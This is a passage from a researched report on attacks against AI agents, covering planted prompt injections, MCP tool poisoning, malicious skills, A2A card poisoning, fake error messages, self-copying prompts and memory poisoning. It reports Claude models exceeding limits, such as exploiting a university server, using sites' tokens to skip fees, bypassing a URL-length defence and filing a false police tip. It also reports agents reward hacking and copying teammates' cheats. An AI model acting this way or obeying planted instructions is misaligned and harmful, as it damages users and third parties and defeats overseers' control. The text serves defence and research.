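Semantic manipulation is the hardest class to define as an attack, because ordinary advertising does much the same. It works because wording affects a model's conclusions even when the facts don't change, so the text need not contain an instruction or a false statement. In one experiment that Franklin and colleagues cite, shopping agents read distressing stories before choosing groceries on a budget, and their choices became less nutritious. A supplier could use loaded language to influence the purchasing assistant in a similar way, and a filter that searches for commands would not detect this.

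Franklin and colleagues acknowledge that their classes overlap. They list EchoLeak as a data exfiltration trap, a kind of behavioural control, but it also depended on getting text past the checks on what Copilot read. Agent data injection fits the scheme less well. It distorts the agent's perception, but the text can be in plain view, whereas their content injection class concerns differences between what machines and people see.

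The evidence is much stronger for some classes than for others. Franklin and colleagues describe systemic and human-in-the-loop traps as more theoretical, and expect them to emerge as agents become common in the economy. Franklin was more confident in a social media post, quoted in The Decoder's *Google Deepmind study exposes six traps*, where he wrote that every type of trap has "documented proof-of-concept attacks". The paper's wording is easier to defend. It calls one systemic trap, in which several agents each read a harmless fragment of an attack and combine the fragments, "currently more hypothetical", and its evidence for that trap comes from related attacks on single models.

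### How common planted instructions are

Google researchers searched Common Crawl, a public archive that takes a snapshot of two to three billion web pages each month, for phrases typical of prompt injections. They used the company's Gemini model to assess the matches, then checked the results by hand. Most of the initial matches were in articles about prompt injection. The real injections included pranks, attempts to make assistants promote a business, and requests for AI systems to stay away. One page lured agents to a second page that never finished loading.

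A smaller number were malicious and tried to steal data or destroy files. These malicious cases rose by 32 percent between November 2025 and February 2026, but Google gave no absolute figures, so it is hard to tell how much the rise matters. Most of them looked like experiments or pranks by individual site owners, and Google saw little use of the advanced techniques that researchers had published in 2025. It expects attacks to become more common and more sophisticated.

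Khodayari and colleagues searched about half of the October 2025 snapshot, or 1.2 billion pages, and confirmed 12,075 injections on 9,676 pages, about eight in every million. The affected pages belonged to only 285 sites. Site operators wrote 81 percent of the injections, while less than 2 percent came from comments and other user posts.

This suggests that most injections on the open web are part of a dispute between site owners and the companies that collect their content. The most common injection is an instruction to ignore previous instructions and return random numbers, which would spoil an automated collector's data. Others forbid the use of personal information or are meant to expose bots that fill in forms. Only 13 of the 15,387 injections in the full collection, which also drew on two other search services, were attempts to extract secrets or system prompts.

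The most recent count, by Nakibly and Babo, covers 142.7 million reports, proposed changes and comments on GitHub, mostly from the year to September 2026. They found 2,281 hidden texts aimed at AI agents, but only 43 were attacks, about one per 3.3 million items. Two-thirds of the hidden texts were notes that projects had left for their own agents, for instance to stop two agents from starting the same job.

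Such texts rose from 7.0 to 15.4 per million new reports and proposed changes between June and September. Nearly all of the increase came from projects' notes to their own agents. There were 15 attacks in June, 11 of them filed by a single account, followed by 5 in July, 8 in August and 4 in September. GitHub shows no sign yet of the growth in attacks that Google reported for the web.

The notes give attackers a new opening, because anyone who can comment can copy their format. Nakibly and Babo found 47 notes that recorded an approval or a skipped check. An agent that accepted a forged version of one might let malicious code through, although the researchers saw no such attack.

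The attacks on GitHub were fewer but better prepared than those on the web. More than half addressed a specific agent that the project was running, and nine named that agent's tools or output fields, so the attackers must have studied the project first. The most common aim was to steal passwords or access tokens. One attacker instead wanted points in a small game on the chat service Discord. Players could request features, which a coding agent then built, and his request included a secret bonus of a million points for himself.

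Nakibly and Babo replayed the 43 attacks against five models, and one small, fast model carried out 19 percent of them. When the researchers removed HTML comments from the text, no model carried out any of the attacks. Some of the attackers may have been security researchers, since six of the attacks sent data to services that researchers often use to prove a flaw is real.

All these counts depend on judgements about intent, which automated tools make poorly. An AI classifier labelled 1,019 of the GitHub texts as attacks, but Nakibly and Babo checked each one by hand and agreed on only 32. They also found 11 attacks that the classifier had labelled as something else.

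The counts also miss some kinds of attack entirely. The two web searches looked for known phrases, so they would not find a forged sender or a reused button number. The GitHub search covered only hidden text. None of the searches could access private mailboxes, where the emails for EchoLeak and ShadowLeak would have arrived and where the purchasing assistant receives its invoices.

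## Attacks through connected tools, and harm done with them

A web page affects the furniture maker's purchasing assistant only when the assistant reads it, but the descriptions of its tools are in the prompt for every task. Whoever writes those descriptions, or runs the software behind them, therefore has a more lasting way to influence the agent than the author of an email. An agent also acts through its tools, so they determine what an attacker can make it do.

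### How an agent connects to a tool

MCP splits the work between a client, which is part of the harness, and a server, which offers one or more tools. The server can be a program on the firm's computer or a service that another company runs over the internet. When the harness connects to a payment server, it requests a list of tools and copies their definitions into the prompt. If the model later requests a payment, the harness passes the details to the server, which makes the payment and returns a result.

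The risk begins before the first connection, because someone may install a lookalike tool, one whose name or appearance imitates a trusted tool. The marketplaces that list MCP servers do little to prevent this. According to a blog post by the cloud storage company Box, researchers submitted a malicious test entry to eleven marketplaces, and nine accepted it.

In tool poisoning, the attacker hides instructions or false claims in a tool's description or output. A person approving a tool may see only its name and a short summary, while the model receives the full description. The model doesn't have to call the poisoned tool for the attack to work, because a description in the prompt can affect how the model uses other tools. A server can also change a tool's description after someone has approved it.

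When the model calls a tool, the tool's code may do more than its description states. The result can contain planted instructions, as a web page can, or be false. If the payment server reported that a successful payment had failed, the assistant might pay the supplier twice.

Local servers add another weakness. The harness starts them by running a command from its settings, so an outsider who can change that command can run their own program on the machine. OX Security, which sells software security products, reports in *Anthropic design choice Exposes 150M+ Downloads and up to 200K Servers* that it used this weakness to run commands on six live platforms. The 200,000 servers in the title are an upper limit, and OX counts just over 7,000 as exposed. Anthropic replied that the behaviour is by design and that developers are responsible for checking what goes into the command. That is reasonable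 in principle, but OX's results suggest that many developers are not doing these checks.

### Four demonstrations with Claude

Kong and colleagues tested several of these routes in 2025 by connecting Claude models to publicly available MCP servers. For the tool poisoning test, they gave Claude Sonnet 4 one server for reading files and another for sending Gmail. They added text to the file-reading tool's description instructing the agent to read the user's SSH keys, which give access to other computers, email them to an outside address and not mention it. When the user next used the tool, Claude sent the keys through the Gmail server, which the researchers had not tampered with.

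In another test, the researchers changed the code of a command-line tool so that it also deleted a chosen file whenever it ran a command. Claude triggered the deletion by requesting an ordinary command, so nobody had to trick it into deleting anything. Claude tended to list the remaining files afterwards, which could have exposed the deletion, so the researchers used the tool's description to tell it not to.

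The third test used a legitimate tool that returned a malicious result. Claude Opus 4 searched a collection of documents, one of which contained an instruction to gather the computer's environment variables (settings that often include passwords) and send some of them out through the chat service Slack. Claude followed the instruction. But the user had told Claude to perform any actions that the search returned, so this test is weak evidence about what happens when a user only wants information.

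The remaining test had a malicious user instead of a malicious tool. Claude Sonnet 3.7 followed the user's request to open a password-free command line on the computer and to add the code that opens it to a file that runs whenever a terminal starts.

Kong and colleagues report that all four attacks worked but give no success rates, so the tests show that these routes existed, not how reliable they were. Newer models may resist three of the four, as GPT-5.2 resisted nearly all planted instructions in the AgentDojo tests. A better model would not necessarily help against the altered command-line tool, because the harmful step happened in code the model did not control.

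### Agent skills

An agent can also gain abilities from a skill, which is a folder of written instructions and sometimes scripts. Anthropic introduced skills in October 2025, and Claude Code, Codex and Gemini CLI all support them. The agent at first loads only a short summary of each skill. It reads the full instructions when a task seems to match, and runs any scripts when it needs them. The furniture maker might install a skill for comparing suppliers' quotes, with a page of instructions and a script that converts currencies.

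A skill's scripts run with the agent's permissions. *Agent Skills in the Wild* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a "consent gap" between what users think they are approving and what a skill can do. Once a user approves a skill, it can keep reading and writing files, downloading code and opening network connections without asking again. In December 2025, researchers at Cato CTRL demonstrated the problem with a skill advertised as a tool for making animated images. It secretly downloaded and ran MedusaLocker, a program that encrypts a victim's files for ransom.

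To find out how common such risks are, Liu and colleagues collected 42,447 skills from two marketplaces in December 2025. They removed duplicates, very short entries and skills not in English, which left 31,132. Automated scanners flagged 12,847 of these, which a Claude model then assessed. It confirmed at least one vulnerability in 8,126 skills, or 26.1 percent of the 31,132. The model's results varied somewhat between runs, so the researchers estimated the true figure at between 23 and 30 percent. Two experts also labelled a sample of 200 skills. They judged 86.7 percent of the skills that the system flagged in this sample to be vulnerable, and the system flagged 82.5 percent of all the skills they judged vulnerable.

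"Vulnerable" here covers malicious code, careless code and code that could be dangerous in the wrong circumstances, because the system could not reliably tell them apart. In a sample of 1,218 skills, the most common problem was not specifying which version of other software the skill should use. That is poor practice, since a later version could be malicious, but it is not an attack. The system also flagged 67.4 percent of security-testing skills, many of which have to do dangerous things to be useful. Without that category, the overall figure falls to 24.8 percent.

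The audit found high-severity patterns in 5.2 percent of skills, and Liu and colleagues say such patterns strongly suggest malicious intent. This is the audit's closest measure of how many skills are malicious, but it may include harmless ones. The system assigns severity by the type of pattern, and one high-severity pattern is downloading a script from the internet and running it, which legitimate installers also do. The audit may also have missed malicious skills, because it left out 7,353 entries whose files had already disappeared, and malicious skills were probably more likely than others to be among them.

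OX Security has published a more recent and much larger count. Infosecurity Magazine reports that the company analysed 542,207 open-source components between July and October 2026, including MCP servers, skills and packages from npm and PyPI, the main public collections of JavaScript and Python code. OX sells products that address the problem, so it has an interest in the results looking serious. Its percentages for skills also have a different base from the audit's, which is easy to miss because the number 26 appears in both.

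| Count | Share | Out of | What it measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skills audit | 26.1% | All skills analysed | Any vulnerability, malicious or not |
| Skills audit | 5.2% | All skills analysed | A high-severity pattern |
| OX Security | 26% | Skills it had flagged | Prompt injection or tool poisoning |
| OX Security | 22% | MCP servers it had flagged | Prompt injection or tool poisoning |

OX's percentages describe what suspicious components contain and don't measure how many components are suspicious. For MCP, an early study cited by Liu and colleagues is better evidence of how common the problem is. It found that 7.2 percent of servers were vulnerable and 5.5 percent showed signs of tool poisoning.

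### Why checking the code is not enough

Companies can already check the software packages they install by scanning the code for known dangers, keeping to one version and verifying that their copy has not changed. But the harmful part of a tool description or a skill can be a sentence in plain English.

Liu and colleagues give the example of a skill that tells an agent to summarise the user's SSH keys and include them in its reply. The skill exposes the keys but contains no suspicious code. In a preliminary comparison, they found that standard code scanners missed nearly all threats of this kind. The gap is large because 88.5 percent of the skills they analysed had no scripts. Among the skills that OX flagged, none ran code on installation, but 44 percent contained instructions to send data out.

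Suspicious sentences are also harder to find than suspicious code. An instruction to email each month's invoices to an outside address could come from a thief or from the firm's accountant. A scanner would need information about whose address it was to distinguish the two. The audit's system missed some malicious skills that described harmful actions in innocent-sounding terms.

OX reports that 67 percent of MCP servers ran on infrastructure controlled by their publisher. Even if the publisher posts the source code, a customer can't confirm that the server runs that code, or notice when the running code changes. Businesses have long depended on remote services they can't inspect, but an ordinary program usually takes only the fields it expects from a reply, while a model reads the whole reply and may follow instructions in it.

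It is less clear how often a tool turns malicious after people have come to trust it. OX found that 82 percent of the malicious tools were already malicious in the first version it saw. This suggests that turning malicious later is less common, although some tools may have changed before OX first saw them. Keeping to an approved version would not protect a customer from a tool that was malicious from the start.

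### Harm through the agent's own permissions

An attacker who controls an agent often doesn't need to break into anything else. OX's research lead, Moshe Siman Tov Bustan, told Infosecurity Magazine that "the agent already has the permissions it needs." An attacker could use the purchasing assistant's mailbox to send convincing fraudulent invoices to the furniture maker's customers. An agent that can change a database could delete it, and one with a tool for cancelling all orders could stop the business for a day.

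Kong and colleagues point out that the damage can reach people who have no connection with the agent. A compromised coding agent could add a hidden flaw to a shared software project and so pass it on to everyone who uses the project. They also consider physical harm, such as a hypothetical farm agent that applies too much pesticide because its pest records are false. Such harm can be hard to detect, since the farm agent's logs would show a normal response to the recorded pests.

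A malicious user can use the same permissions to attack other systems without hijacking the agent. Liu and colleagues cite GTG-1002, an espionage campaign in which state-sponsored attackers used Claude Code with malicious MCP servers. The agent explored networks, collected passwords and moved between systems, doing 80 to 90 percent of the tactical work without human direction.

### Unintended actions on real websites

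Agents can also misuse their permissions when nobody is attacking. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), published on 9 October, describes cases in which Claude models took unintended actions on real websites, some of which belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic attributes most of the cases to "persistence". The Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia crime website* (2026) quotes Anthropic's definition of the term, in which a model that can't complete a task works around a restriction instead of stopping.

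In the clearest example, described in Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*, Claude Mythos Preview was using a university's public analysis tool when the tool returned an error. The model found a script on the university's server that would provide any file on request, and used it to get the script's own code. It then exploited a flaw in that code to run commands on the server and finish its calculation.

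In two other cases, Claude Mythos 5 obtained public data without paying the usual fee. Both sites gave an access token to every visitor's browser, and the model used the token to query the data directly. Few human visitors would notice such a token, but an agent that reads a page's underlying files can find it easily.

Several models also used free link-shortening services to get around one of Anthropic's own defences, a limit on the length of web addresses that some of its page-fetching tools accept. The limit is partly meant to block injection attacks. An address can carry stolen data, as it did in EchoLeak. The models had no harmful purpose, but an attacker could benefit from the same trick.

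On 18 July, Claude Haiku 4.5 was making up example tasks and performing them on randomly chosen web pages. On a Philadelphia police page about an unsolved murder, it filled in the tip form with a false claim to remember seeing someone who matched the description, although the page described no suspect. Its instructions prohibited logging in and sharing personal information but not submitting forms, so this case, unlike some others, involved no workaround. Anthropic reads the transcript as the model producing sample content, not trying to deceive anyone.

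The police website marked the tip as spam, and nobody forwarded it to investigators. Anthropic found the submission on 28 September and told the police in early October. The department called the two-month delay "unacceptable".

Anthropic considers the impact of all these cases minimal and rates them as much less serious than the four incidents in Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). In those incidents, Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during security tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the real internet.

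After the October cases, Anthropic cut off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring was reliable. It also tested new safeguards against the reported cases, and they blocked every one. However, the developers of the safeguards knew what those cases looked like, so the safeguards may not block a different workaround. Anthropic did not measure how often agents behave this way. Many of the cases began with unclear or impossible tasks, which also occur in ordinary office work. For example, the purchasing assistant might find that a supplier's order form doesn't work and look for another way to place the order.

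### The Binance theft

On 29 October 2026, hackers stole about $6.3 billion from Binance, the world's largest cryptocurrency exchange, after using one of the company's AI tools to get further into its systems. The FBI blamed a North Korean group. The Block's *Binance says hackers used fake job interview, internal AI tool* (2026) summarises the company's first incident report.

The campaign began in June, when an engineer who wanted to install an AI coding tool downloaded a tampered copy of Homebrew, a program for installing other software. Binance noticed and replaced the computer, but the attackers had already learned about the engineer's role and colleagues. In September they approached another employee with a fake job offer and persuaded him to download a coding assignment that infected his work computer.

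On 20 October the attackers used that computer and the internal AI tool to take control of two other engineers' devices. One device had permission to deploy containers, which are packages of software that run on a company's servers. Nine days later the attackers used stolen credentials to deploy a container with a malicious script, which started the theft. Binance says it has frozen or intercepted about $2.85 billion of the assets.

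Commentators disagree about how much the AI tool mattered. The day after the theft, analysts quoted in The National's *Binance hack shows AI could make crypto attacks 'more dangerous', analysts warn* (2026) saw no sign that AI had played a part, but Binance had not yet published its report. According to UA.News' *Expert says Binance's internal AI was used in hack*, the security executive Ori Segal later called the tool the new element in the attack, because discussion usually centres on AI that hackers bring. Segal said the other steps needed no language model: the infected installer, the fake recruiter, the reused credentials and the overly broad deployment permission.

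Binance named "compromised internal AI tooling" as one of several techniques, in a statement quoted in The National's *Binance says fake job interviews and internal AI tool used* (2026). ITPro's *Fake interviews, compromised laptops, and dodgy software packages* refers to a flaw in the tool, but also quotes Liam Salsi of Talion Cyber Security, who found it "astounding" that a few compromised laptops could lead to such a large loss. Salsi argued that Binance should have kept its systems and assets more separate.

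The dispute is hard to settle because these accounts leave out how the attackers used the tool to reach the other devices. They may have tricked a model into misusing its authority, which would make Binance's tool a confused deputy with billions of dollars at stake. But if the tool accepted commands from any employee's computer and had access to the engineers' machines, the attackers could have done the same with ordinary remote-administration software that had that access.

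## Attacks between agents

When the furniture maker's purchasing assistant calls its payment tool, ordinary software carries out the request, but when the assistant orders glue from the supplier's sales agent, a second model reads the request, plans a response and may hand part of the work to agents the furniture maker doesn't know about. An attacker can target any of these agents or the messages between them. A company that splits one job among its own agents faces the same risk, because one misled agent can affect the rest.

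### How agents find one another and delegate work

*A2A v1.0* (Ghumare, 2026) describes how the current version of the A2A protocol works. An agent's operator publishes an Agent Card, a file that gives the agent's name, its skills, where to reach it and how to authenticate. A client, which is often another agent, fetches the card and sends a message describing the job. The remote agent can answer at once or open a task, which has an identifier and a state such as working, completed or failed. When the task is complete, the agent returns the results.

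The client never sees the remote agent's model, tools, memory or plan. Companies can therefore work together without revealing how they built their agents, but the furniture maker can't tell whether the supplier's agent did the work itself or passed it on.

Cards describe skills with names, tags and examples, but A2A doesn't define what these mean. Developers either write their own rules for matching jobs to agents or have a model read the cards and choose. If a model chooses, text written by outsiders enters the client's prompt, as a tool's description does.

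A client can fetch a card from a fixed address on the operator's website, look it up in a registry, or read it from settings a developer prepared. The A2A Project's *agent discovery* page mentions company catalogues and public marketplaces as possible registries. A2A has no standard for registries, so each company has to build or choose its own.

### Registries and direct connections

Kong and colleagues compare protocols that rely on a central server with protocols in which agents contact one another directly. A2A allows both.

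A registry lets a client search for a capability, such as selling wood glue, without having a supplier in mind. But every client relies on the same list, so an attacker who corrupts it can reach many of them at once. For example, in false registration, the attacker registers an agent whose name and description closely imitate a real supplier's. Kong and colleagues found that two registry-based protocols, from IBM and a group called AGNTCY, did not specify who could register. (IBM's protocol has since merged into A2A.) An attacker could also register so many agents that searches slow down and real suppliers can't get onto the list.

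Poisoned descriptions misstate what an agent does or contain instructions for the model that reads them. If the registry ranks its results, an attacker can also stuff a description with popular search terms, as the owners of malicious websites do to rank higher in search engines. In some designs, the central server that lists the agents also assigns their work, and an attacker can flood it with long tasks until it has no capacity for anyone else's.

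When agents connect directly, nobody oversees the whole exchange, although there is also no shared list to corrupt. In an example from Kong and colleagues, two agents are writing a chess program, and one keeps producing faulty rules while the other keeps rejecting them. A central server could notice the loop and stop it, but each agent sees only a reasonable reply to its last message. Direct messages may also cross networks that neither operator controls, where an attacker could read, change or replay them. Encryption prevents most of this, and A2A supports it, but setup mistakes can leave gaps.

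These differences have exceptions. Agents that meet through a registry may still exchange messages over the open internet, and two directly connected agents can avoid an endless loop if either harness limits the number of rounds.

Kong and colleagues tested a poisoned agent description, or card, in A2A. They set up an honest agent and a malicious one and asked a client to book a flight from Beijing to Shanghai with "the most feature-rich agent". In 20 trials with neutral cards, the client chose each agent some of the time. They then changed the malicious agent's card to include six claims that it provided the richest features and an instruction to select it first. After that, the client always chose the malicious agent, which returned an invented flight and a link to a fake payment page.

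They do not report how many trials they ran after the change. The user's request also matched the card's wording closely, so the test can't show whether the boast or the command made the difference. If the boast was enough, a filter that removes commands from cards would not help, and the client would need independent evidence of what each agent can do.

### Impersonation and weak links

An attacker can impersonate a trusted agent in either arrangement. In the second part of the A2A guide, Ghumare describes "shadowing", in which an attacker copies a trusted agent's card and changes only the address, so that clients send their work to the attacker. The current version of A2A specifies exactly how to sign a card, which lets a client detect such a change. But a valid signature shows only that the card hasn't changed since the owner of a particular key signed it. Because a fraudster can also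 sign a card, the client must separately decide whether to trust the key's owner.

Attackers can also target a well-protected agent by taking over a weaker one that it relies on. In a hypothetical case from Kong and colleagues, a logistics company's agent gets its forecasts from a weather agent. An attacker puts a hidden trigger in the weather agent, which makes it issue a false warning of heavy rain whenever a request mentions certain places. The logistics agent then cancels flights, although nobody has broken into the company's own systems.

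### False error messages

Many multi-agent systems have an orchestrator, an agent that divides a job among other agents and uses their reports to decide what happens next. In *Multi-Agent Systems Execute Arbitrary Malicious Code*, Triedman, Jha and Shmatikov (2025) distinguish the content that agents produce from information about how the work is going, such as status reports and error messages. Their attack imitates the information about how the work is going, which an orchestrator needs to recover from ordinary problems.

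In the simplest version, a user asks the system to show the contents of a file. The file begins with a fake error message saying that the reader lacks permission and must run the file as a program to get access. The file-reading agent returns this message as its result. The orchestrator tries to fix the apparent error by having another agent run the file, and its code gives the attacker remote control of the computer. The file-reading agent has become a confused deputy, because the attacker's text now looks like a report from a trusted agent.

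Triedman and colleagues tested three open-source frameworks, AutoGen, CrewAI and MetaGPT, with five orchestrators and four models from OpenAI and Google. They ran each combination of framework, orchestrator, model, request and error message ten times. In the main test, a web page led the agents to download and run a malicious file. This attack succeeded on average 45 to 64 percent of the time, depending on the orchestrator. Three older templates for indirect prompt injection worked at most 1 percent of the time.

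The researchers present this as a new class of attack, but the fake error also contains a planted instruction, so it could equally count as better-disguised indirect prompt injection.

The results also show that a system can be unsafe even when its underlying model is careful. Systems built on GPT-4o never ran malicious code when a user directly asked them to, but they ran it in 58 to 90 percent of attempts in the web attack. In one run, the coding agent refused to write malicious code, so the file-reading agent wrote some itself, with a comment saying not to execute it, and a third agent executed it. In several other runs, the coding agent recognised the danger and added warnings to the code, but reported success to the orchestrator, which then ordered that the code be run.

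All four models are now old, and newer ones may be harder to fool, but attacks still succeed in more recent work. *Beyond Single-Model Injection* (2026) tested 14 attack routes specific to multi-agent systems on a system of six agents and measured a 31.2 percent success rate. Four changes to the system's architecture reduced the rate to 4.2 percent.

### Prompts that copy themselves

A planted instruction often stops at the first agent that reads it, because that agent passes on a summary or an answer without the instruction. The attack in *Prompt Infection* (Lee and Tiwari, 2024) avoids this by telling each agent to copy the whole attack into its output. MASLEAK, which extracts system prompts from chains of agents, spreads in a similar way.

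The infectious prompt has four parts: an instruction to abandon the agent's original job, new tasks for the agent based on its role, a shared note in which agents collect data, and an instruction to copy the prompt. In the researchers' example of data theft, an agent that reads web pages, the only one exposed to outside content, picks up the prompt and passes it to a database agent, which adds internal records to the note. A coding agent then writes a program that sends the note to the attacker.

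Lee and Tiwari used GPT-4o and GPT-3.5 Turbo to test scams, false content and links to malware with 360 pairs of user requests and attacks, and tested data theft separately. Triedman and colleagues summarise the success rate on GPT-4o as over 80 percent. When agents saw only part of the message history, success was about 20 percent lower than when they all saw everything, because one agent that failed to copy the prompt could stop the attack from spreading. With partial history and no copying instruction, the attack rarely got past two agents.

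Copying has a drawback for the attacker because it gives each agent more to do. When all the agents could see the full history, data theft in larger teams worked slightly better without copying. GPT-4o was infected more often than the weaker GPT-3.5. Attacks on GPT-3.5 often failed because the model made an error or did nothing, while GPT-4o, once compromised, carried out the instructions precisely.

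The researchers also simulated towns of 10 to 50 agents that chatted in random pairs, starting with one infected agent. Every agent in a town of 10 was infected after about 5 turns, and every agent in a town of 50 after about 11. The infection spread quickly at first, then more slowly as fewer uninfected agents remained. It died out unless the prompt also made the agents' memory systems rate it as highly important.

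Zhou, Li and colleagues (2025), in *CORBA*, use copying to stop agents from working at all. CORBA stands for Contagious Recursive Blocking Attacks. If P is the attack prompt, the aim is that

agent(P) = P

so an agent that receives the prompt produces the same prompt again. It sends this to its neighbours and also back to itself, which keeps it busy and uses up computing resources. In theory, the attack eventually blocks every agent that messages from the first one can reach. The text may contain nothing obviously harmful, so safety training gives a model little reason to refuse it.

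The researchers ran ten trials of each setup in two frameworks, AutoGen and Camel, and gave the prompt to one randomly chosen agent in each trial. In groups of ten agents that shared a chat, the prompt blocked between 30 and 92 percent of the agents, depending on the model and framework. A simpler looping command blocked 31 to 64 percent.

CORBA's advantage was clearer when each agent could message only certain others. It then blocked 57 to 98 percent of agents, compared with 32 to 82 percent for the simpler command. CORBA spread fastest in star-shaped networks, where every agent is linked to a central one. In a separate test with six agents in free conversation, it blocked nearly all of them within 20 turns.

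### Altered messages

An attacker can manipulate an agent by changing messages in transit, without planting a prompt in a document or taking over an agent. He, Lin and colleagues (2025) call this attack Agent-in-the-Middle in *Red-Teaming LLM Multi-Agent Systems via Communication Attacks*. Their attacker can read and alter only the messages sent to one victim agent, and doesn't know how the rest of the system works. A separate model writes the altered messages. After each exchange, it assesses how far the victim has moved towards the attacker's goal and adjusts the next message.

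He and colleagues connected GPT-4o agents in four ways and gave them exam questions and programming problems. On the exam questions, one goal was to shift the letter of the final answer four places, for example from A to E, and another was to make the system refuse to answer. The table gives the success rates for biology questions in AutoGen.

| Arrangement | Who can exchange messages | Answer changed | Refusal |
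|---|---|---|---|
| Chain | Each agent passes its work to the next | 93.1% | 96.3% |
| Tree | Agents discuss in pairs, then report to a parent agent | 40.7% | 93.7% |
| Complete | Every agent can message every other | 43.9% | 94.9% |
| Random | The links are redrawn for each question | 51.5% | 89.2% |

A chain is the most vulnerable to a changed answer because every later agent builds on the victim's output. When agents discuss the question, the others can object to an invalid answer, such as E on a test with only options A to D. Discussion gave much less protection against refusals, perhaps because it is easier to persuade agents that a request is too risky to answer. The protection also depended on which agent the attacker chose. In the complete arrangement, targeting the third agent to speak instead of the second raised the rate of changed answers from 43.9 to 95.3 percent.

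He et al. also attacked two systems that imitate a software company, aiming to add a function that scans the user's files. In MetaGPT, where the agents work in a chain, the attack succeeded in at least 75 percent of attempts whichever agent they targeted. In ChatDev, it never worked through the agents playing the chief executive and chief product officer, but it worked 45 to 69 percent of the time through the chief technology officer and the programmer. They attribute the failures to ChatDev's fixed goals and outputs for each phase, which leave less room for an unexpected request.

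These experiments assume that the attacker can already alter messages, so they measure the damage after encryption has failed or an intermediary has been compromised. That assumption may be realistic for some systems. *Attack the Messages, Not the Agents* (2025) points out that exchanges between agents often lack rigorous checks of who sent a message and whether anyone has changed it. The paper trains a model to spread its tampering over several rounds and keep it inconspicuous.

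### Why authentication is not enough

Signatures and encryption can stop someone from forging a card or altering a message. They would not have stopped the fake error messages or Prompt Infection, because every message in those attacks came from the agent named as its sender. If an outsider hijacks the supplier's sales agent with a planted email, the agent keeps its keys, so the furniture maker's assistant will still recognise it as the usual supplier. An agent with a genuine identity can also lie about its abilities, as the malicious agent in the flight experiment did.

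Lee and Tiwari tested whether it helps a model to know that a message comes from another agent. Putting the sender's name in front of each message cut the success of Prompt Infection by only 5 percent. When they also added special symbols throughout the agents' text, all the attacks they tried failed. However, those attacks were handwritten, and the symbols alone let through 76 percent of attacks once the researchers had adapted the prompt to them. Labels therefore have some value alongside other safeguards, but a message from a trusted agent can still be unsafe.

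Delegation makes it harder to tell whose authority lies behind a request. Suppose an employee asks the purchasing assistant for glue, the assistant delegates the order to the supplier's agent, and that agent delegates delivery to a courier's agent. If the courier's agent needs approval for an extra charge, A2A lets it pause its task and ask for authorisation. The supplier's agent and then the assistant can also pause and pass the request up, so two other agents may have reworded it before the employee sees it.

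A2A has rules to limit the risk. According to Ghumare, requesting authorisation does not grant it, and an agent must not assume that a credential given for one step also covers later messages. Credentials should be sent through a separate channel, because every agent in the chain could read them if they were sent with the messages. These rules protect passwords and access tokens, but the employee still has to work out whether the charge is for the order she placed.

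Investigators may struggle to find out which agent caused a failure. Ghumare notes that a single request can pass through several layers of software, each monitored separately, and that a client can't inspect the remote agent's internal steps. Kong and colleagues add that a small error early in a long exchange can greatly affect the final action. A wrong delivery address could come from a hijacked supplier agent, a false record in the courier's database or an honest mistake by the assistant, and the three companies would need to compare their logs to find out which.

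### Cheating that spreads without an attacker

Agents can also lead one another to misbehave when nobody is attacking. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 preregistered experiments on this, focusing on reward hacking, which means getting a passing score by exploiting a flaw in how the work is graded. The experiments involved six commercial models and 20,111 agents, counting an agent again in each round it played.

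Each agent received a programming problem with one faulty test, which correct code could not pass. The instructions forbade writing code to fit the tests and told agents to stop and explain if they couldn't complete the task. An agent could honestly fail the test or report it, or cheat by writing code that gave the wrong answer the test expected.

Most of the experiments used an OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Luna. When its agents worked alone, 7 percent cheated. Vaid then put agents in teams with a shared record of their teammates' code, where an automatic check labelled each piece accepted or rejected. In the first round, when the record was empty, 33 percent cheated. A further experiment traced this increase to a sentence telling agents that code would be accepted if it passed the visible tests. Once an accepted cheat appeared in the record, 94 percent of the agents that saw it cheated, compared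 with 4 percent of those that saw only honest work.

Rejecting the cheat only partly prevented further cheating. In one experiment, an AI reviewer approved 1 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents who then saw them still cheated. Warnings from honest agents worked better if they came early. Despite a warning, 82 percent of agents cheated when the record had already labelled the cheat as accepted, compared with 20 percent when the cheat had no label.

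Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents, in which each agent saw the latest code from six neighbours, without labels. Each network contained one planted cheater and 64 planted honest agents. Among agents with at least one cheating neighbour, 44 percent cheated, compared with 2 percent of the rest. After three rounds, cheating reached 30 percent when the honest agents stayed silent and 12 percent when they posted warnings.

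When the networks moved on to a second problem, none of the 3,055 agents cheated. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated in the experiments that included it, and it reported the faulty test all 84 times it saw an accepted cheat. But models may behave differently in other settings. Vaid cites another 2026 study in which an earlier Claude model copied cheats from teammates' code far more often than GPT-5.5 did.

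This is indirect evidence about deliberate attacks. It shows that an agent can change how others behave just by letting them see its work. An attacker who controlled one agent in a team could do the same on purpose, and a filter that looks for planted instructions would find none. Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, roughly as such an attacker would.

But the cheat also solved a problem every agent had, since honest code could not pass the test. A payment to a thief would not help the furniture maker's other agents finish their work, so they would have less reason to copy it. Such an attack would probably spread more easily if it looked like a shortcut, such as a record of orders that went through faster because an agent skipped checking the supplier's bank details.

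## Attacks that persist in memory and cross from one interface to another

A false record in an agent's own memory can mislead it just as well. If the purchasing assistant has saved a false note about a supplier, it may act on the note weeks after the web page or email behind it has disappeared. Planting such a note is called memory poisoning. The attacker has to succeed only once and need not still be active when the harm occurs. *MemoryDojo* (Yang, Bullwinkel et al., 2026) gives the example of an email that misstates where a user wants outgoing invoices forwarded. An agent without lasting memory might leak one invoice, but an agent that saves the false preference could leak every later invoice too.

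### How an input becomes a lasting note

*From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (Dash, Ge and colleagues, 2026) describes four ways for outside text to enter an agent's memory. The text may contain a command to remember something, which the agent obeys. If the system prompt tells the agent to save anything useful, a false claim only has to look useful to be saved. Text can also enter memory when the agent summarises a long conversation to save space. An attacker can repeat a claim in several documents so that it seems important enough to include in the summary, or make a document long enough to trigger a summary. Finally, some agents turn a completed task into a reusable procedure, which may include a step that the attacker introduced.

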